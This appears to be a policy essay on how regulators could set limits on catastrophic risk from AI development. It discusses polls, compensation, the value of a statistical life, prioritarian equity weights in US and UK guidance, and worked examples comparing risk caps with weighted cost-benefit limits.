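In September 2026, Public First polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico about the direction of AI policy. In each country, between 45% and 51% wanted AI development to slow down to reduce the risks, and between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for their benefits, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In France,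 62% did, according to Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026). Some of those who wanted more powerful models may therefore have wanted them despite seeing a serious danger.

The wording of a poll matters a good deal. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. That figure combines people who would accept the technology if it were proven safe with people who would not accept it at all.

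*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical proposals for regulation. They generally preferred proposals that put safety before innovation, put governments rather than companies in charge, and set international rather than national rules. International rules suit a risk that crosses borders, because an international body could represent people who can't vote in a national election.

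People can like AI and still want strict limits on its risks. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Attitudes vary between rich countries. Half of Americans think AI's effects on society are already negative, compared with 35% of people in the continental European countries covered by Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

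Many people do not expect to share in the gains from AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to eliminate jobs than to create them, and many were pessimistic about its effect on economic inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). If they are right, going ahead would fail Hansson's test for many of the people exposed.

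The polls about slowing AI and accepting a risk of catastrophe come from rich countries, so they cannot test Jones's prediction that poor people would accept more risk in exchange for growth. Answering a poll is also not the same as giving consent, because the respondents had no power to refuse and most had probably never had to think about the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of catastrophe.

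### Paying people for the risk

Compensation could make a risk worth accepting for people who would otherwise gain little. They would have to receive it before a catastrophe, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be $10 per person, or $80 billion worldwide. For a 5% risk, it would be $500,000 per person, or $4,000 trillion in total, which is more than 30 times the world's yearly output. This is probably too low, since the agencies' figure comes from small risks and people usually want proportionally more to accept a large one.

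Actual payments would probably be much smaller, because poor people tend to accept less money for the same risk. Paying each person what she would accept therefore makes the poorest people the cheapest to endanger. A given sum does a poor person more good, so a prioritarian might welcome the payments but still object to paying poor people less. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid valuing the farmer's life below the shareholder's.

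Shared ownership would tie people's gains to the success of AI instead. Everyone in the world might receive shares in the leading AI companies, or a public fund might pay out part of the companies' profits. This could meet Hansson's demand for a fair share without anyone having to put a price on a life. But shares in future profits are worth little to a patient who will die before the profits arrive, and if AI caused a pandemic, only the survivors could collect those profits. A company's promise to share later is also weaker than a transfer of shares now, since its owners might be powerful enough by then to break the promise.

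Neither arrangement replaces consent. If the taxi driver handed each passenger $1,000 and then jumped the bridge without asking, they would still have good reason to be angry. Some people would refuse the risk at any price, for example because they do not want to gamble with their children's lives. Since one person's refusal cannot decide the matter for everyone, some of them will face the risk against their will whatever the majority decides, and compensation may be the most others can offer them.

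Having a say in the decision also affects how much people receive. If developers needed agreement from poor countries as well as rich ones, the poor countries could bargain for cheap medicines or a share of ownership. They might still settle for too little, because a gain of 0.21 is enough to make a 5% risk worthwhile for someone at level 4. A vote would therefore protect the farmer better if a standard for a fair share were set before bargaining began.

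## How could priority to the worst off be written into a risk limit?

A regulator could cap the risk to the most exposed people, give extra weight to badly off people when comparing gains with losses, or combine a cap with a duty to share the gains. The last option is probably the most workable because it stops large gains in rich countries from outweighing deaths in poor ones and relies on fewer disputed numbers than weighting does.

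### What a small risk of death is worth

Governments usually judge safety rules by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what each person would pay for a policy or accept as compensation for it. For risks of death, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though nobody would agree to certain death for that sum.

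Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, explain that the value rises with wealth for two reasons. A richer person usually loses more well-being by dying, and each dollar she spends on safety costs her less well-being. In their simulations, a year in which someone consumes c dollars gives her well-being of ln(c / 1,000), where $1,000 is roughly the minimum for survival. An extra dollar adds 1/c, so in money the year is worth

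c × ln(c / 1,000).

That comes to about $23,000 for someone who consumes $10,000 a year and $460,000 for someone who consumes $100,000. The richer person gets only twice as much well-being from the year, but the analysis values her safety 20 times as highly. An AI company that applied this method worldwide could improve its results by shifting danger from rich countries to poor ones.

Within a country, governments almost always avoid the problem by using one average value for everyone. Officials who tried to vary it by income or age have met sharp public criticism.

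### A prioritarian alternative

In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of a small cut in someone's risk of death by how much it raises social welfare, instead of by what that person would pay for it. They used American data on incomes and survival to compare people at the 90th and 10th percentiles of income. The value of a statistical life, which is based on willingness to pay, was generally more than 20 times as high for the richer person, and about 30 times at age 40. On the utilitarian measure, reducing the richer person's risk was worth up to three times as much as reducing the poorer person's. On the prioritarian measure, it was worth between 1 and 1.5 times as much with a γ of 1 (the logarithm), and only 0.5 to 0.7 times as much with a γ of 2.

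A simple case shows why income almost stops mattering when γ is 1. Suppose a 40-year-old will live to 80 if she survives this year, and every year of her life brings the same well-being, u. Saving her raises the logarithm of her lifetime well-being by ln(80u) − ln(40u) = ln 2, whatever u is. A richer person would gain more from surviving, but she has also had a better life so far, and the two effects cancel. In the real data, the rich still have a small advantage, partly because they live longer.

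The table extends this case to other measures and ages. The richer person consumes $100,000 a year and the poorer one $10,000, and everyone who survives this year lives to 80.

| Measure | Richer person's value, compared with a poorer person of the same age | 20-year-old's value, compared with a 60-year-old on the same income |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | 20 times | 3 times |
| Utilitarian | 2 times | 3 times |
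| Prioritarian, square root | 1.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | The same | 4.8 times |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | Half | 9 times |

The 20-year-old has three times as many years to lose, and priority strengthens her claim further because she would die after a much shorter life. Adler and colleagues proved that when two people differ only in age, both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism always favour the younger one more than utilitarianism does. This gives the "fair innings" idea from medical ethics a basis in welfare economics. The value of a statistical life does not consistently favour the young in this way, since for some income groups it rises during early adulthood before it falls.

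A regulator who switched to the prioritarian measure would therefore stop giving less weight to deaths in poor countries. She would also count a catastrophe in those countries as somewhat worse because their populations are younger.

The measure also affects how much to spend on safety and who should pay. Hammitt and Treich describe a simulation by Adler in which a policy lowers the average risk of death by one in 100,000. If the policy protects only the poorest fifth of people, cost-benefit analysis and utilitarianism justify spending less on it than if it protects everyone equally, but ex post prioritarianism with a γ of 2 justifies spending more. Utilitarians and prioritarians would also accept a higher total cost if people paid in proportion to their incomes. A levy on AI companies' profits could therefore justify a larger safety programme than an equal charge on every household.

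### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

A government does not need a prioritarian measure to conclude that it spends too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine published estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They arrive at a 1% chance that an average American will die in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times her chance of dying in a car accident. They then consider a $400 billion programme that would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade:

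1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

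With the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The weakness in this estimate is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is their own judgement of what the programme would achieve. On the cautious figures, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one chance in 65,000.

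Weighting Americans by income would change this result very little, because the calculation already values every American life equally. Counting people in other countries would change it far more. The same 0.1 points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide. If the analysis valued each life at the same $7 million, the programme would be worth about $17.8 trillion, or 27 times as much. If it instead valued each life by what that person could afford to pay, the lives of the poorest would add almost nothing to the total.

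Equity also matters when counting what people lose from efforts to reduce risk. A safety programme's budget overstates the loss of well-being if rich taxpayers fund it, while lost income understates the harm to poor patients if a pause in AI development keeps a cheap medicine from them.

### Equity weights in official guidance

In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget encouraged federal agencies to give more weight to costs and benefits for people with low incomes. Its formula was

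weight = (income of the group / national median income)^(−1.4).

Under the guidance's weights, a dollar counted as $4.70 for a group on a third of the median income and as about 10 cents for a group on five times the median. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that agencies could choose when to use the weights but still had to publish unweighted estimates. They could also count effects on foreigners abroad in some cases.

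Febrizio and colleagues report that the Office has since rescinded the guidance, in February 2025, and brought back the 2003 version. Two months later, its director also replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version, as Vought (2025) told agencies in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

The American weights were utilitarian, not prioritarian, because they reflected only the declining value of extra money. The value of a statistical life is the well-being someone would lose by dying, divided by what an extra dollar is worth to her. Multiplying it by a weight that matches what the dollar is worth to her leaves only the lost well-being, which is what utilitarians measure. A prioritarian would need another weight for how well her life is going. The guidance also told agencies not to apply income weights to deaths if they already used the same value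 of a statistical life for everyone.

For an AI risk limit, the weights would therefore matter mostly for economic gains and losses. They could be enormous if used worldwide. With the same formula, a dollar for someone at a fiftieth of the American median would count as about $240. Equitable Growth (2025) describes a worry about the "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on people with very low incomes dominate all others. Weights this large could justify a high risk of catastrophe if AI brought growth to the poorest countries, but would make the growth count for very little if it stayed in rich countries.

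British guidance still supports weighting. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the manual for judging public spending, includes distributional effects in the social value of a proposal. The new edition more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where they are relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. But HM Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. An official following the guidance could give extra weight to a poor family in Britain and leave out a farmer abroad who faced the same danger from a British AI system.

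### Separate limits for people and for accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries often set risk limits that apply however large the benefits are. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its best-known figures in 2001. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public exposed to a hazard for the benefit of society as a whole. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

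Large accidents have their own limits. The Health and Safety Executive regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. For accidents at nuclear sites that kill 100 or more, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million.

A cap on each individual's risk and a limit on the chance of an accident can rule out different dangers. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of releasing a gas cloud that would kill 50 of its 1,000 neighbours, with the wind determining which 50. Each neighbour's yearly risk is only 1 in 40,000, which is below the individual cap, but the accident is likely enough to break the accident limit. If the plant instead exposed a single family to a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, it would meet the accident limit but break the individual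 cap.

The British figures do not carry over easily to extinction. The cap for members of the public would allow a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that everyone dies, or about 1% over a century. If the permitted chance of an accident fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year. The limit that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, 0.001% per century, is 1 in 10 million a year, which lies between the two. Nobody designed the British figures for a disaster on this scale, so a regulator would have to choose a number for extinction directly.

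A cap on individual risk protects the most exposed people, who may not be the worst off. A well-paid engineer at a plant may face more danger than a poor family across town. To give priority to the worst off, a regulator could set a stricter cap for people who are already badly off, as American oil and gas rules do for places near schools and hospitals.

### Three designs and one AI system

Suppose two in every ten people live in rich countries at a well-being level of 81, and the other eight live in poor countries at 25. A new AI system would raise everyone in the rich countries to 100 and do nothing for anyone else. A catastrophe would reduce everyone's well-being to 0. For every ten people, the total gain is 38 and the total loss is 362, so the utilitarian break-even risk is 38/400, or 9.5%.

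One design would cap the risk to the most exposed group. Applying the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year over ten years gives a cap of about 0.1%. The developer would have to estimate each group's risk separately. If the system carried a 0.05% risk of killing everyone and a further 0.06% risk of a pandemic that killed only people in poor countries, the average person's risk would be 0.098%, just under the cap. But people in poor countries would face a risk of 0.11%, so the developer could not release the system.

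Another design sets the limit at the weighted break-even risk. With square-root weighting, the weighted gain for every ten people is 2 × (10 − 9) = 2, and the weighted loss is 2 × 9 + 8 × 5 = 58. The limit is 2/(2 + 58), or 3.3%, about a third of the utilitarian limit. Weighting people's prospects instead of their outcomes raises the limit to 6.6%.

The remaining design keeps the 0.1% cap and also requires the developer to share the gains. Suppose sharing leaves the total gain at 38, and that people in rich countries then gain 7 each and people in poor countries gain 3 each. The table shows which systems each design would permit.

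| System | Cap for the most exposed | Weighted break-even risk | Cap with a duty to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk, gains stay in rich countries | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |
| 2% risk, gains shared | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |
| 0.05% risk, gains stay in rich countries | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| 0.05% risk, gains shared | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The weighted design permits a 2% risk of killing everyone even though eight in ten people would gain nothing. Extra weight for the worst off lowers the value of the rich countries' gains, but large enough gains can still outweigh the danger to everyone else. The limit would also rise from 3.3% to 10.5% if a catastrophe halved people's levels instead of taking them to zero. A developer that wanted permission would have an incentive to argue for the 10.5% limit and for a small γ.

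But the weighted design is the only one that allows more risk when the benefits go to the people who need them most. If all 38 units of gain went to the poor countries, the limit would be 5.9%, or 11.4% with weights on prospects, which is higher than the utilitarian limit. The fixed caps would still rule out a 2% risk, which is a drawback if the system would cure diseases that kill poor people and nothing safer could do so.

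A regulator could use weighted calculations to choose the cap, then apply the cap itself to individual systems. The regulator could calculate the weighted limit for several plausible values of γ and several ways the gains might be spread, and publish the results before any company had a product at stake. Companies would then translate the cap into capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, starting from the risk to the most exposed group instead of the average risk.

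The duty to share the gains needs its own standard, because a token payment would satisfy a rule that only required everyone to benefit. A regulator could instead set the percentage of the gains that must reach poor countries, and require the developer to hand over part of it, such as licences to produce medicines, before releasing the system.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain for weights to matter?

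In the example, weighting lowers the limit from 9.5% to 3.3%. With or without the weights, someone who puts the risk at 1% would go ahead and someone who puts it at 20% would hold back. Since estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of three, the weights will often not change the decision.

This is a good reason not to spend years arguing about γ, but it doesn't justify ignoring distribution. The duty to share does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. People can also know, for example, who would be more exposed to a pandemic without knowing how likely AI is to cause one.

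Some critics go further and say that nobody can put numbers on such risks. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) replies, much as Harsanyi did, that even doing nothing amounts to a bet on how likely the harm is. He wants agencies to make their estimates openly and improve them. But he warns against relying on the numbers alone, because extreme events can be far more common than familiar statistics suggest. For example, the largest monthly rise in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but it would have been about 16% if prices had followed a normal distribution.

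The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, the expected loss from a catastrophe can become infinite under standard assumptions about utility. This seems to imply that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the danger. Phillips-Robins notes that capping the loss avoids this conclusion but makes the answer depend on where the cap is set. Priority for the worst off makes the problem worse, because it gives more weight to people's losses as they approach having nothing. Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies also explain in words why a policy makes sense. For an AI system, this explanation could describe how a disaster might happen, who would probably die first and what they stood to gain.

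### Should redistribution be left to taxes?

Many economists think that safety rules should aim for the largest total benefit and that governments should help the poor through taxes and transfers. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains why redistributing through regulation doesn't easily avoid the economic costs of taxation. If a rule gives larger net benefits to people with lower incomes, people gain less from earning more, just as they do under an income tax, so they work a little less and pay less tax.

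Hemel proposes that agencies estimate this cost with a figure that tax economists already use, the percentage by which taxable income changes when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Suppose that figure is 0.25%, the tax rate is 30%, and a rule effectively cuts what people keep of each extra dollar from 70 cents to 69. That is a cut of about 1.4%, so taxable income falls by about 0.36%. If the people affected earn $100 billion, the government loses about $107 million in tax. Hemel objects to counting the benefits of redistribution while ignoring this loss, not to equity weights as such.

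The objection has force when a country shares the gains from AI among its own citizens. A tax on AI profits would probably do that better than complicated conditions on each release. The objection is much weaker across borders, because no world government can tax AI shareholders in California and send the money to farmers in Malawi. Sharing the gains across borders may also discourage work less. Hemel points out that a rule does not discourage work if its benefits depend on a characteristic that people can't change by earning more, such as height. Birthplace is another, so a fund that paid every adult in a poor country the same amount would give them little reason to work less, apart from being richer.

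Taxes also come too late for the victims of a catastrophe. A regulator should therefore limit the risk in advance and leave most redistribution to the tax system wherever that system can do it.

### When states put their own citizens first

A government that counts only its own citizens will accept more risk to everyone else. In the example, the rich countries' weighted limit would be 10% if they ignored the poor countries, 5% if they gave a foreigner half the weight of a citizen, and 3.3% if they counted everyone equally. Whom a government counts can therefore matter as much as how much priority it gives the worst off.

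National self-interest still supports some protection for foreigners, because measures that prevent a worldwide catastrophe protect everyone. Shulman and Thornley add that countries can afford more if they share the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries. This reasoning doesn't support protecting people in poor countries from dangers that mostly threaten them, such as a pandemic that rich countries expect to contain.

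Putting citizens first is also easier to defend for benefits than for harms. Most people accept that a government may build hospitals at home before it builds them abroad, but far fewer would accept that it may expose foreigners to a deadly risk to make its citizens richer. A cap on the risk to the most exposed group fits this view, because it lets a government spend its money at home but limits the danger it can impose on people abroad. The cap could also appeal to governments that care little about foreigners, because an agreement that limited the danger from their own companies would protect their citizens from other countries' companies.
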